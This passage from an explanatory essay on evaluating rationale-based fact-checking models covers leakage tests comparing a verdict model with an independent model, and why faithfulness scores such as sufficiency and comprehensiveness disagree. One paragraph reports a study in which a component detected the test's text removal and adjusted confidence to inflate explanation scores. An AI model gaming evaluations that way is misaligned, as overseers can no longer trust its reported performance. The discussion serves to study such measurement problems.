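The rationales raise the system's score 30 points above the claim-only score, but the independent model gains only 14 points from the same sentences. If that model read evidence as well as the system's verdict model, the remaining 16 points would have to come from the selector's choices.

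A gap between the two models may also arise because the independent model is weaker. It trained mostly on irrelevant sentences, while the system's verdict model trained on sentences much like those in the test. Some gap is normal, since REAL-X lost seven points on handwritten digits even though its training prevents a private code.

Testing both models on evidence that people marked can help distinguish the two readings. Suppose the system's verdict model gets 88% right and the independent model gets 84%. The independent model's weakness would then account for about four of the 16 points. If the scores were 88% and 73%, weakness could explain nearly the whole gap. This comparison is imperfect because human-marked sentences may be clearer than the system's own rationales, and a weak model can do well on clear evidence.

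Looking at individual claims is more informative. Suppose only the system was right on 190 claims and only the independent model was right on 30, which produces the 16-point gap. The builder shows people the 190 claims with their rationales. If they reach the right verdict on 150, the rationales contained the evidence for those claims and the independent model failed to use it. If they reach it on 40 and answer "can't tell" for the rest, the system was getting verdicts right from sentences that don't justify them. A few of those would be lucky guesses, but leakage would be the best explanation for so many.

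The 16-point gap should not be reported as the size of the leak. A weak independent model makes the gap too large, and a leak like the one in the Holt example does not increase it.

### When faithfulness scores disagree

Many papers test explanations with general faithfulness scores instead. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from the ERASER benchmark. Sufficiency measures how much a model's confidence in its verdict falls when it is given only the rationale (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness measures how much confidence falls when the rationale is removed (larger is better). The third, infidelity, checks whether numerical importance scores predict how the model's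 output changes.

Suppose a document states twice that a bridge cost $4 million. It also mentions that auditors withdrew a report that put the cost at $6 million. A model that reads the whole document assigns a 0.95 probability that the claim "The bridge cost $4 million" is supported. All probabilities in this example are invented.

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability without the rationale |
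|---|---|---|
| One of the $4 million sentences | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The sentence about the auditors | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The $4 million sentence scores better on sufficiency, because confidence falls by only 0.01 when the model sees only that sentence. Removing the sentence about the auditors lowers confidence by 0.35, compared with 0.02 for the $4 million sentence, so the auditor sentence scores better on comprehensiveness.

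Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness is a good test for leakage. In a select-then-predict system, the verdict model reads only the rationale, so sufficiency is perfect even if the rationale is a code for the verdict. The scores are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* added a component that detected when the test had removed part of the text and adjusted the model's confidence to improve the scores. On FEVER, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words from 0.04 to 0.91, while the model's F1 score fell only from 90.7 to 90.0.

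Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because each tests a different claim that an explanation can make about a model, not because of measurement error. The choice of score therefore has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting an error in either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4.

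An editor who wants to challenge the verdict on the bridge is in a position similar to that applicant's and needs the sentence about the auditors, but a reader who only wants to check the cost is better served by the sentence that states it.
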